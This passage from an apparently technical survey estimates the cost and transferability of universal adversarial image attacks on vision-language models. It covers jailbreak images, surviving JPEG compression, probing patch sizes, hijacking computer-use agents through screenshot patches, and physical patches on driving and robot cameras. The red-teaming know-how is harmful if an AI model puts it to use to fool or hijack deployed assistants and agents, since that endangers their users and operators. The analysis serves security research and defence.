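An attack that sends no queries to the victim still has to run a surrogate. DO-UAP's two passes over its training images amount to 60,000 surrogate runs, the same as the number of queries in the example above. Each run provides more information than a query, because it returns a gradient for every pixel value instead of one answer. The $12 estimated earlier for a DO-UAP pattern is also far less than the $376 for 60,000 queries to Opus 5.5. A zero-query attack can therefore be cheaper, but only if suitable surrogates exist and the pattern also works on the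 victim. If only one pattern in ten works, the expected cost of finding one that does rises to $120.

The attacker also cannot tell which pattern works without querying the victim model. Checking ten candidates on 100 images each takes 1,000 queries, and an attack whose best pattern is chosen this way has used the model's responses, even if the optimisation sent no queries. Some attackers may combine the two methods by refining a surrogate-built pattern with a limited number of queries. The cost of such an attack includes both the GPU hours and the queries.

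## Does one perturbation work on other models?

An attacker who builds a pattern on surrogate models pays the fixed cost F once and can then try the pattern on any number of victim models. If it works on ten of them, the fixed cost is F/10 per model, but if it works on none, all of F is wasted. Published transfer rates range from almost zero to about 90 per cent, so differences in transfer rate can affect the cost per successful attack more than most savings in GPU time.

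### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has one row for each perturbation and one column for each victim model. The entry T_ij is the success rate of perturbation i on victim j. If the attacker used victim j to make the perturbation, the entry is a white-box result and doesn't count as transfer. The remaining entries in a row have an average, a worst case and a best case:

$$\text{average}_i=\sum_j w_jT_{ij},\qquad \text{worst}_i=\min_j T_{ij},\qquad \text{best}_i=\max_j T_{ij}$$

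The weights w_j add up to 1. Most papers weight all victim models equally, but for cost accounting it is better to weight each model by the share of altered images it receives. An attacker who spreads images across many services can expect the average result across models, while an attacker with a single, unknown victim can rely only on the worst result. Phrases such as "up to 80 per cent" refer to the best result.

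The X-Transfer experiments by Huang and colleagues provide a small matrix of transfer results. They made perturbations on one CLIP encoder and on pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. The victim models use none of these encoders. Success is the share of its normal captioning score that a victim model loses on MSCOCO photographs.

| Surrogates | OpenFlamingo-3B | LLaVA-7B | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | Average | Worst |
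|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 39.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 44.8% | 32.2% | 21.0% |
| 32 | 47.1% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 37.2% | 24.2% |
| 64 | 53.3% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 64.1% | 43.9% | 28.6% |

Transfer also depends on direction. In the same experiments, patterns made on transformer encoders worked on convolutional ones, but those made on convolutional encoders did poorly on transformers. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim model should therefore start with a pattern made on a transformer encoder.

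### Models that share an encoder

Perturbations transfer most easily between assistants that share a vision encoder. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, and Kim and colleagues' pattern works on both for one fixed cost, with corrected success rates of about 94 and 82 per cent. The attacker needs the exact encoder, so this is a white-box attack under Huang and colleagues' stricter definition.

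Models that share an encoder the attacker doesn't have can still react very differently to the same pattern. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 both use EVA-CLIP in the X-Transfer tests, yet on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the 64-encoder pattern lowered MiniGPT-4's score by 4.0 per cent and BLIP-2's by 67.3 per cent. These are the lowest and highest of that pattern's 16 results on assistants. The two models take images at different resolutions, so the program has to stretch the pattern by different amounts, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also share an encoder, and Huang and colleagues list them at the same resolution, yet their captioning scores fell by 53.3 and 29.6 per cent respectively. The connecting layers and the language model evidently affect how much damage a disturbed image vector does.

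### What a pool of surrogates costs

X-Transfer saves computing time by running only a few of the pool's encoders at each step, favouring those that the current pattern fools least and those rarely used so far. With the pool of 16, one pass over the photo collection ImageNet took 8.0 GPU-days when all 16 encoders ran at every step, 2.3 with four and 0.3 with one. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that is $384, $110 and $14. Success with one encoder per step was close to that with all 16, so the attacker gets most of the benefit of variety by changing encoders over the course of the run.

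The rule for selecting surrogates adds little. Averaged over eight classification datasets and nine CLIP encoders not used to make the perturbation, the success rate was 48.4 per cent with a single surrogate, 66.9 per cent with surrogates picked at random from the pool of 16, and 69.2 per cent with the full method. The choice of photographs also matters little, since replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO lowered the success rate only to 65.4 per cent.

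Larger pools brought smaller gains on these encoders, reaching 73.6 per cent with 32 surrogates and 75.6 per cent with 64. The gains continued on assistants, as the matrix shows. The published times cover only the pool of 16 surrogates. The largest pool runs 16 encoders per step and includes some much bigger ones, so it probably takes longer than 8.0 GPU-days.

For patches, the result rises from 49.9 per cent with the smallest pool to 96.0 per cent with the largest. But Huang and colleagues also cut the penalty on patch size to a third of its original value as the pool grew, so some of the improvement may come from larger patches.

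### Commercial models

Xu and Tang (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, build their attack, UnivIntruder, with one public CLIP model and send no queries to the model under attack. UnivIntruder makes a pattern meant to cause a model to classify any picture as a class the attacker names in words. They report success rates of up to 84 per cent on image search engines, including Google and Baidu, and up to 80 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude-3.5.

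Lu and colleagues retested UnivIntruder alongside their own TarVRoM-Attack and a simpler universal baseline. They made patterns for 100 target pictures and tried each on 30 new photographs, using the similarity pass mark of 0.3 described earlier.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal baseline | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% | 27.8% | 8.7% |
| UnivIntruder | 17.9% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
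| TarVRoM-Attack | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% | 44.8% | 15.9% |

The baseline beats UnivIntruder on average but loses to it in the worst case. TarVRoM-Attack does best on both measures, but it succeeds about four times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude.

A pattern's success on new photographs depends heavily on how many photographs were used to make it. On GPT-4o, patterns made from 2, 5, 10 and 20 photographs succeeded in 9.0, 27.0, 42.3 and 61.7 per cent of cases. Patterns made from two photographs worked on 95 per cent of the photographs used to make them, so a high success rate on those photographs does not show that a pattern will work on others.

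An image-specific attack also transfers to closed models, which affects the break-even calculation. FOA-Attack reached 93.0 per cent success on GPT-4o. The universal pattern succeeds about two thirds as often, so it needs roughly 1.5 times as many images to break even as it would at equal success. On Claude, FOA-Attack reached only 18.0 per cent, and the factor is about 1.1. FOA-Attack's noise has to be computed again for each new photograph, because its success on GPT-4o drops to 3.3 per cent when it is reused.

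An attacker with many targets can also reuse some of the training across them. Lu and colleagues first train a common starting pattern and then adapt it to each target picture. On GPT-4o, 50 rounds of adaptation gave a success rate of 54.7 per cent, slightly higher than the rate after 300 rounds from a blank start. Training the starting pattern takes extra computation, so the method saves computation overall only when there are enough targets.

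Fang, Fang and Wang's MMAS, made on LLaVA, reached 38 to 50 per cent on commercial models. MMAS also alters the question's embedding, so this result is hard to compare with those of attacks that change only the image.

Besides the models in the table, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5, Gemini-3 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of these papers covers GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Rates differ so much between GPT-4o and Claude that older models' rates are a poor guide to those of the three untested models.

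### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found far less transfer. They tested more than 40 open VLMs, looking for single images that would make a model give useful answers to many harmful requests. Every image worked on the model used to make it, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model.

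Using several surrogates didn't help either. The researchers optimized images against three groups of eight VLMs, and each image worked on all eight members of its group but on no model outside it. Fooling eight models took about as many steps as fooling one, though each step took more compute, so difficulty attacking the groups doesn't explain why the images failed on other models.

The next tests used models that were almost copies of the surrogate. Three started from the same weights and were trained on the surrogate's data plus some extra. On these, the image raised the share of harmful and useful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the surrogate. A fourth model had the same starting weights but went through two training stages instead of one, and the image had no effect on it. Using groups of eight near-copies gave almost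 full transfer to most of the close relatives but still none to the two-stage model, though few attackers will have that many near-copies of a closed commercial system.

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of transferable jailbreak images, and a later result supports their caution. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that UltraBreak images made on one surrogate model transfer substantially better than earlier optimised images. They tested six open models and three small commercial ones: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. The 2024 failures were therefore at least partly due to the methods of the time, although success on small models may not carry over to a provider's strongest models.

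### Why the figures conflict

Different success criteria explain much of the variation in reported transfer. Huang and colleagues also made targeted patterns, and with the largest pool, unseen CLIP encoders matched the image to the attacker's sentence rather than to any ordinary label in 80.4 per cent of cases. Assistants' captions for the same kind of image scored only 11 to 18 out of 100 for word-sequence overlap with that sentence. TarVRoM-Attack's success likewise drops sharply under the strictest keyword test, and in VisInject far more answers were disturbed than contained the target phrase.

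A strict criterion can't explain all of the jailbreak failures, though. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how probable the desired answer was under each victim model, which would reveal a small shift even if the model still refused. The images made on groups of eight models did not transfer by that measure either.

Shared encoders explain the high rates reported by Kim and colleagues but not those of X-Transfer, whose pool contained none of the victims' encoders. They also don't explain why jailbreak images failed to transfer between models that shared an encoder. A likely reason is that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their images through the entire VLM, so the images could depend on details of the connecting layers and the language model. The two-stage model's resistance fits this explanation. A direct test would be to optimise one pattern through the encoder alone and another through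 the whole model, with the same goal, and try both on the same victims.

Some headline figures are inflated because they report only the best results. The 64-encoder X-Transfer pattern has 16 results on assistants (four models, four datasets), with an average of 38.1 per cent and a maximum of 67.3, so both "38 per cent" and "up to 67 per cent" are accurate descriptions of it. Researchers can also select results by their choice of surrogate. Four patterns made by Fang and colleagues' method averaged 24.2, 24.3, 50.0 and 51.6 per cent on the nine unfamiliar encoders. A researcher could report only the 51.6, although an attacker who picks one of the four at random can expect 37.5.

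UnivIntruder's original figure of 80 per cent is a maximum, and the retest used target pictures instead of class names. Both differences probably contributed to the drop to 17.9 per cent. UnivIntruder also assumes that the attacker knows the list of labels the victim chooses from, but an assistant that answers in free text has no such list. For the 2024 jailbreak images, reporting only the maximum would make little difference, because even the best results showed hardly any transfer except to the near-copies.

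### How many successes one pattern buys

Suppose an attacker sends n altered images to each of M models. The pattern works on a share p of the models, and on those it succeeds with a share s of the images. If it never succeeds on the others, the expected number of successes and the fixed cost of each are

$$S=Mnps,\qquad \frac{F}{S}=\frac{F}{Mnps}$$

For a $110 pattern, 20 models, 1,000 images per model and a success rate of 50 per cent on the affected models, this gives:

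| Share of models affected | Expected successes | Fixed cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1.1 cents |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2.2 cents |
| 10% | 1,000 | 11 cents |
| 5% | 500 | 22 cents |

Even if the perturbation has only a 5 per cent chance of working on each model, the cost per success is low because the attacker has 20 models to try. An attacker who cares about only one model has a 5 per cent chance of about 500 successes and a 95 per cent chance of none, so the average of 25 is a poor guide to the result they will get.

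If patterns fail independently, making more of them improves the odds that at least one works on a particular model. With p at 10 per cent, ten patterns cost $1,100 and give a 65 per cent chance of this. But a model that resists one pattern often resists the next. On VizWiz, each of the four X-Transfer patterns lowered MiniGPT-4's score by between 4.0 and 6.8 per cent, whatever the size of the pool.

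By the same formula, a more transferable pattern that costs eight times as much must produce eight times as many successes to match the cheaper pattern's cost per success. In the captioning matrix, going from one surrogate to 64 multiplied average success by only 2.3. The cheaper pattern may therefore have a lower cost per success even though the more expensive one does more damage per image. An attacker who can alter only a limited number of images would still have reason to choose the more expensive pattern.

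### When the victim changes

A pattern that works today may fail after the provider updates the model. Schaeffer and colleagues made a jailbreak image using a VLM that had been trained for one pass over its data, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. The share of answers that were both harmful and useful fell from about 87.5 per cent to about 40 per cent after three passes. Without an attack, the share was about 30 per cent. With the clean-rate correction, the image's effect fell from 82 to 14 per cent. The extra training used the same data and was not meant to defend against the attack.

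If the provider updates the model every L days and the pattern survives each update with probability r, its expected life is L/(1 − r) days. With n altered images a day, the universal attack can expect to break even only if

$$\frac{nL}{1-r}>N^{*}$$

DO-UAP's break-even point on ALBEF was about 8,200 images. At 100 images a day, the attacker reaches it in 82 days, which fits between quarterly updates. At 50 a day, it takes 164 days, so the pattern would have to keep working after at least one update.

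The value of r depends on what the provider changes. The results for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 suggest that a pattern made on a public encoder has a good chance of still working if the provider retrains only the language model. Further training of the encoder is more likely to break it. Measuring r directly would require testing one fixed pattern on successive versions of the same commercial model.

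If a model update stops an attacker's pattern from working, the attacker can't repair it by rerunning the optimisation on the same surrogates, because they contain no information about the update. The attacker needs surrogates closer to the new version, or has to query the new version itself. The old pattern may still reduce the number of queries. Xu and Tang report that combining UnivIntruder with existing query-based attacks cut the queries needed by nearly 80 per cent. A similar reduction would bring the 70,000-query patch attack down to about 14,000 queries.

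## What limits an attack on a deployed system?

In most tests so far, the researcher adds the pattern to a picture and feeds the result straight into the model. In a deployed system, a website may compress the picture first, and the model's software may then resize or crop it. The user asks a question the attacker has never seen, sometimes about several pictures at once, and in some attacks a camera has to capture the pattern first. Each of these conditions can weaken a fixed pattern. Also, many attackers can alter only a small share of the images a system receives.

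### Compression

Websites commonly store uploads as JPEG files. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. It rounds the fine waves most heavily, so compression can remove faint pixel-level noise while preserving the visible content.

Kim and colleagues tested their universal pattern on pictures compressed at JPEG quality 90, a mild setting on a scale from 1 to 100. If an attack succeeds on a share *s* of images, the attacker must alter 1/*s* images on average for each success. The table gives this number for short answers that name the main object, at the similarity threshold of 0.9. The last column uses the success rate after the clean-rate correction.

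| Model | Success, no JPEG | Success, JPEG | Attempts per success, no JPEG | Attempts, JPEG | Attempts, JPEG, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.1% | 49.3% | 1.04 | 2.03 | 2.27 |
| LLaVA | 97.5% | 63.5% | 1.03 | 1.57 | 1.88 |
| InstructBLIP | 94.1% | 71.3% | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89.9% | 80.2% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.4% | 88.5% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

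LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL look equally vulnerable without compression, but when images are compressed, the attacker needs almost twice as many per success on LLaVA-1.5. This hardly matters to an attacker who can alter every upload at almost no cost, but it nearly halves the number of successes for one who can alter only fifty images.

The corrected column still uses clean rates measured on uncompressed pictures, and compression alone may change some answers. Two of the weaker attacks on InstructBLIP's captions scored higher after compression, one rising from 42.9 to 48.2 per cent. Testing compressed pictures without an attack would show how much of this comes from JPEG compression alone.

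A provider can also compress or smooth incoming pictures on purpose. Jain and colleagues say such processing takes little compute and is easy to add without retraining, but is only partly effective against attackers who adapt to it. These attackers apply random compression and blur while optimising the pattern. Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) made a universal border pattern this way in *SteeringFrames*. Processing strong enough to remove the pattern's effect also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

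### Resizing and cropping

LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. If a user uploads a 1,344 × 1,344 photograph, the software shrinks each side by a factor of four, so each new pixel is roughly an average of 16 original pixels, and fine noise added at full size largely cancels out. An attacker can avoid this by making the pattern at 336 × 336 and enlarging it to fit the photograph, so that shrinking approximately restores it. Laboratory tests often remove the problem. The experiments in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, for example, resize the pattern to suit each victim model before the attack.

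To enlarge the pattern correctly, an attacker must know what the victim's software does, but providers of closed models often don't publish this. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) measured it with ordinary queries, by sending a model pictures of coloured grids and asking how many cells each grid had. When the cells line up exactly with the encoder's patches, all the cell borders fall between patches, so the model miscounts. These errors recur at regular intervals as the cells grow.

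Some models keep a picture's resolution roughly as it is, and for these the interval equals the patch size. Others resize everything to a fixed size S. If the patch size is P and the grid lies on a canvas of L × L pixels, the errors recur every

$$T=\frac{P\,L}{S}$$

pixels. With patches of 14 pixels, a canvas of 672 and a fixed size of 336, the model would miscount at cell widths of 28, 56, 84 and so on. Repeating the test with other canvas sizes narrows down P and S, and a further comparison picks the right pair. Hu and colleagues recovered these settings for several Qwen models and for commercial GPT and Claude models. Knowing them improved transfer attacks, and also made it possible to build a picture that affects one model but not another that processes images differently.

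The measurement adds to the queries an attacker needs up front. Hu and colleagues used 200 grids for each cell width and repeated the experiment six times, for a total of 1,200 queries per width. Testing thirty widths (an assumed number) would take 36,000 queries, about half as many as the 70,000-query patch attack. An attacker who accepts more uncertainty could run each width once and use 6,000 queries. The attacker can reuse the result in every later attack on the same model until the provider changes its image processing.

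Cropping does a different kind of damage by shifting the pattern relative to the encoder's patches. If the software removes five columns from the left edge, every part of the pattern moves five pixels. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarial patch at different positions on a web page. The patch made the model write the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training, but in none of 96 trials across eight shifted positions. Training with random shifts can make a pattern less sensitive to position, but the pattern then has to satisfy more conditions within the same budget.

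### A question the attacker has never seen

Kim and colleagues optimised their pattern without prompts, but its effect still depends on what the user asks. On Qwen2.5-VL, where the pattern changed nearly all the short answers, the VQAv2 score fell only from 78.8 to 42.8, so the attacker must alter about 2.8 images for each correct answer lost. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the score fell from 59.9 to 43.8, or 6.2 images per lost answer. On ScienceQA, it fell from 76.0 to 66.3, or 10.3 images per lost answer.

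The question makes much less difference on LLaVA-1.5, where the TextVQA score fell from 61.3 to 0.6. The score on ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice, fell from 73.4 to 0.7. This is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. An operator would notice this quickly, so the attack with the lowest cost per lost answer may also be usable for the shortest time.

These tests used uncompressed images. Multiplying the loss from compression by the loss from a new question is not a safe way to estimate their combined effect, because the same images may withstand both. Liu and Lao have published all 147 attacked images from VisInject, so others could test compression and unfamiliar questions together.

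### Other images in the same request

Users increasingly give a model several pictures at once, and an agent that opens a web page may receive many. *LAMP*, published in March 2026, considers an attacker who places advertisements or posts pictures in comments. The attacker does not control the question or the number and order of the other pictures.

The researchers optimised the patterns on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, with 17,000 training examples and a limit of 12/255. The loss lowers the probability of the correct answer and pushes the model's internal vectors away from their usual values. A "contagious" term makes the tokens of unaltered pictures attend more to those of altered ones, which spreads the damage. Another term weakens the link between a picture and its label, such as "image 2", so the pattern depends less on its place in the request.

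With two altered pictures per request, the LAMP attack made seven models answer wrongly in 75.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 56.3 per cent for the best earlier attack in each setting. An attacker therefore needs 1.3 requests per wrong answer instead of 1.8. However, *LAMP* counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. If a model normally errs on 40 per cent of the questions (an assumed figure), LAMP raises the error rate by 35.8 percentage points and the best earlier attack by 16.3. The attacker then needs 2.8 requests per additional wrong answer with LAMP and 6.1 with the earlier attack. Both attacks are less efficient on this measure, but LAMP's relative advantage is larger.

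The figures are also harder to interpret because guessing alone produces wrong answers. In NLVR2, one of the five benchmarks, the model has to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. LAMP's rate on that benchmark is 59.7 per cent, about ten points higher.

Altering more than two pictures barely raised success. With two, success was highest when the altered pictures came first, slightly lower when they came last, and lowest when one came first and the other last. It is less clear how much the contagious term contributes, because on the benchmark Mantis-Eval it adds about 3 points in the paper's main comparison but about 12 in an appendix.

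The attack's GPU cost is easy to recover. Making the patterns took 48 GPU-hours, and applying them takes half a second per example. An image-specific method in the same comparison takes 600 seconds, so LAMP breaks even after about 290 examples. Getting two altered pictures into the same request may be harder. If an attacker controls a share *b* of all pictures and a request contains *k* pictures picked at random, the chance that at least two are altered is

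$$1-(1-b)^k-k\,b\,(1-b)^{k-1}$$

For five pictures and *b* = 10 per cent, a request has an 8.1 per cent chance of including at least two altered pictures and a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. For *b* = 1 per cent, these chances fall to 0.1 and 4.9 per cent. LAMP is therefore much better suited to an attacker who can place two pictures on the same page than to one whose pictures are scattered across a website.

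### Screenshots and cameras

A computer-use agent reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard on a user's behalf. An altered picture can harm the user only if it changes the model's text into something the agent's software recognises as a command, and that command works.

Liu and colleagues tested all of these steps with patches of 700 × 500 pixels on two kinds of web page, at a limit of about 32/255. They combined 15 harmful goals, the two page types and four harmless user tasks, and ran each combination on five models, for 600 cases. The model produced the attacker's text in 507 cases, the software recognised the intended action in 282, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 122. The probabilities multiply:

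$$\frac{507}{600}\times\frac{282}{507}\times\frac{122}{282}=\frac{122}{600}\approx 20.3\%$$

The attacker needs 1.2 attempts to get the intended text but 4.9 to get the intended result. Part of this gap may come from displaying the patch on a real page, since the paper sometimes describes the text measure as an offline test. Liu and colleagues attribute failures to rendering, cropping of the visible area, compression and small layout changes. Agents also wrote commands in the wrong format or clicked in the wrong place.

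The average combines very different results for individual agents. With Qwen3.5-4B, the attack achieved its goal in 55.8 per cent of cases. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's text every time, but the attack achieved its goal in none of 120 cases. The conditions favoured the attacker, because each patch was optimised on the model it attacked and stayed at a known position. Attacking an unknown agent would add the transfer losses described earlier.

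An attack seen through a camera has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in a driving simulator. One patch made for all three driving models succeeded in 63.5 to 69.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Each patch made for a single model took about 6,000 queries, from 150 iterations with 40 candidate patches. The method also tests each candidate under five random changes of position, brightness and contrast, so the total is 30,000 if each of these needs its own query.

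A simulator can't reproduce everything that changes how a printed poster looks on camera, such as faded ink or rain on the lens. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a physical test in which researchers attached a universal patch to clothing and filmed it with an infrared camera indoors and outdoors. The patch changed what the models recognised at several distances and angles, but it worked less well at the longest range, where it covers fewer pixels and where folds in the cloth, the wearer's pose and the background temperature affect the image more.

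Disturbing a robot's model does not always make the robot fail its task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that a real robot's smoothing of its movements can partly compensate for bad decisions, so a success rate per video frame may overstate the number of failed tasks. In the paper's physical test, reported as a qualitative result, the robot still failed every task tried with the patch in view. One poster can also affect every camera that passes it, so the attacker pays once to print and place it and nothing per frame.

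### Choosing which images to alter

If the pattern survives all these steps on only some images, an attacker with a small deployment budget gains a lot by knowing which ones. *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) studies this problem on a road-accident monitoring task, using six VLMs and two existing targeted universal attacks, X-Transfer and AnyAttack.

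The attacker applies the pattern to a collection of images, runs them through surrogate models, and records which images it succeeds on. The attacker then uses these results to train a predictor that uses only features of the unaltered images. With this predictor, the attacker can rank new images by vulnerability without querying the victim model, and alter those at the top. When the attacker altered 1 per cent of the images, the highest success rates ranged from 73 to 97 per cent.

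Low-level image statistics accounted for most of the gain. A predictor trained on one attack worked almost as well for the other. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend largely on the image, at least for these two attacks and this kind of scene.

To see how large the gain is, let N be the number of images, *b* the share the attacker alters, and *s* the share of all images on which the pattern would succeed. Success at budget *b* is

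$$A(b)=\frac{\text{successes among the altered images}}{b\,N}$$

An attacker who chooses at random can expect a success rate of *s*, whatever the budget. The lift is the improvement over that rate:

$$\text{lift}(b)=\frac{A(b)}{s}$$

Even a perfect predictor has a ceiling. If there are at least as many vulnerable images as the attacker can alter, every attempt can succeed. Otherwise, the attacker runs out of vulnerable images:

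$$A(b)\le\min\left(1,\frac{s}{b}\right)$$

At *b* = 100 per cent, the attacker alters everything, so selection makes no difference. The study's finding that selection helps most at small budgets partly follows from this.

### One thousand frames in 100,000

If a system processes 100,000 frames and an attacker can alter 1,000 of them, 730 to 970 of those attacks would succeed at the reported rates. The study's abstract describes the improvement over random selection as substantial but doesn't give a success rate for random selection, so the values of *s* in this table are assumptions.

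| Assumed share vulnerable (*s*) | Vulnerable frames | Successes with random choice | Lift at 73% | Lift at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 73 | 97 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 50 | 14.6 | 19.4 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 200 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The same success rate could therefore come from an extraordinary predictor or a modest one. The ceiling rules out only very small values of *s*. If 0.5 per cent of frames were vulnerable, even perfect selection would succeed on only half of the 1,000 altered frames, so a 73 per cent success rate would be impossible.

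The lift can also be used to estimate how much money selection saves when access is expensive. If altering a frame costs $1 and 20 per cent of frames are vulnerable (both assumed), an attacker spends $5 per success when choosing frames at random and between $1.03 and $1.37 when selecting them with the predictor. Training the predictor adds to the cost of selection because it requires running many attacked images through the surrogates.

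A budget of 1 per cent covers only the frames altered, but to choose the best 1,000 frames, the attacker must first see all 100,000, or at least a large share of them. On a live stream, the attacker must decide frame by frame, for instance by altering every frame that scores above a threshold learned from earlier footage. Someone who controls only their own 1,000 uploads has no larger set to choose from and can expect the ordinary success rate for images of that kind.

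The number of successes may also exaggerate the harm. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so 970 successful frames could all come from a few minutes at one junction. The model might also give the attacker's chosen answer on some of the selected frames without any attack, as it would for most ordinary traffic scenes if that answer were "no accident". The rate at which this happens, the clean rate, has to be measured on the selected frames because the rate for the whole stream could be much lower or higher. An attacker who wants to hide accidents needs vulnerable frames that show accidents, and there may be few of these.

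### Why the average can mislead

A standard test alters every image and reports *s*, the share of attacks that succeed. If *s* is 20 per cent, four in five attacks fail when the attacker chooses images at random, but none fail when the attacker has a perfect predictor and a budget below 20 per cent. The study's results suggest that real predictors can come fairly close to this at small budgets.

On LLaVA-1.5, JPEG compression lowers the corrected success rate of Kim and colleagues' pattern from about 96 to 44 per cent. An attacker who alters only the 1 per cent of images ranked most vulnerable could at best succeed on all of them, with or without compression. If those images stay vulnerable after compression, it may barely affect this attacker even though it roughly halves the average success rate. Testing the highest-ranked 1 per cent before and after compression would show whether they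 do.

### The same predictor in the defender's hands

The predictor ranks pictures without using the victim model or an attacked image, so an operator can use it too. The operator could flag the most vulnerable frames and send them to a person or to a second model with a different encoder. Because the predictor carries over between the two attacks tested, the operator may not need to know which pattern the attacker will use. Computing low-level statistics for every frame also takes little compute. However, the operator sees frames after any alteration, and the noise may change those statistics and therefore the ranking.

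Reviewing 1 per cent of 100,000 frames at ten seconds each would take one person less than three hours. But an attacker who expects this can skip the top of the ranking and alter the next frames down. If the operator reviews a share *r*, and both sides use the same ranking, the attacker's success on the next share *b* is

$$\frac{(r+b)\,A(r+b)-r\,A(r)}{b}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of the most vulnerable 1 per cent of frames and on 85 per cent of the most vulnerable 2 per cent. Reviewing the top 1 per cent then lowers the attacker's success only from 90 to 80 per cent, the rate for the next 1 per cent. Review works well if only a small group of frames is vulnerable. If a fifth of all frames are vulnerable, the operator would have to check about 20,000 of them, and a more robust encoder may be cheaper.

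## Which efficiency metrics should be reported?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no standard metric for the cost-efficiency of universal attacks on VLMs. Researchers studying image classifiers and language models have proposed several that could be adapted.

### The nearest thing to a standard

The closest equivalent covers image-specific attacks on image classifiers. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, allow every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the network for each image, and record the smallest perturbation that fools it. This gives each attack a curve of the network's accuracy against ε. Taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image gives a best known curve. An attack's "optimality" is

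$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

where ρ is the accuracy on clean images, ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best known curve. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known result on every image, and 0 if it fools the network on none within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the benchmark's leaderboard, which accepts new attacks.

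This score doesn't carry over directly to universal attacks. It limits the passes per image, but a universal attack uses nearly all its passes before it is applied to new images. The best known curve also uses a different perturbation for each image, so a single pattern would score poorly even if no better universal pattern existed. A universal version could limit the passes for the whole run and compare each pattern with the best universal one found at the same ε.

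Attacks tested under the same settings can still require different amounts of computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested transfer attacks on image classifiers under common settings, and some failed to beat older baselines. AI-FGTM, for example, averaged 36.3 per cent success, compared with 38.3 per cent for the older MI-FGSM. The researchers fixed the number of iterations at ten for untargeted attacks, but some attacks compute several gradients per iteration.

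The formal standards have other aims. The US standards institute NIST (2025) published a taxonomy of attacks and their terminology, and ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, which informs organisations about security threats to AI systems. ISO lists a closer match, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, as under development. It proposes a table for rating how capable an attacker must be to fool an image-recognition system. The rating adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment, which the table would express in terms such as GPU time, number of queries and imperceptibility. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology (C31c)* (2026), the programme entry for a talk on 1 October by one of the project's editors, the team was still working out attack scenarios.

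### Five ways to measure efficiency

Let S(B) be an attack's success rate when the attacker spends at most B hours, queries or dollars. Most papers report S at a single budget. This is easy to understand, but when several attacks succeed almost every time, it hides large differences in the budget each one needs.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found such a case among attacks that make language models answer harmful requests. On the base version of the model Tulu 3, three attacks all succeeded on 100 per cent of requests within ten steps. To reach 50 per cent, however, an attack that uses ready-made templates needed 9.2 trillion operations, while GCG, which uses gradients to search for a harmful suffix, needed 59.3 trillion. Their measure is the lowest cost of reaching a required success rate τ:

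$$C(\tau)=\min\{B: S(B)\ge\tau\}$$

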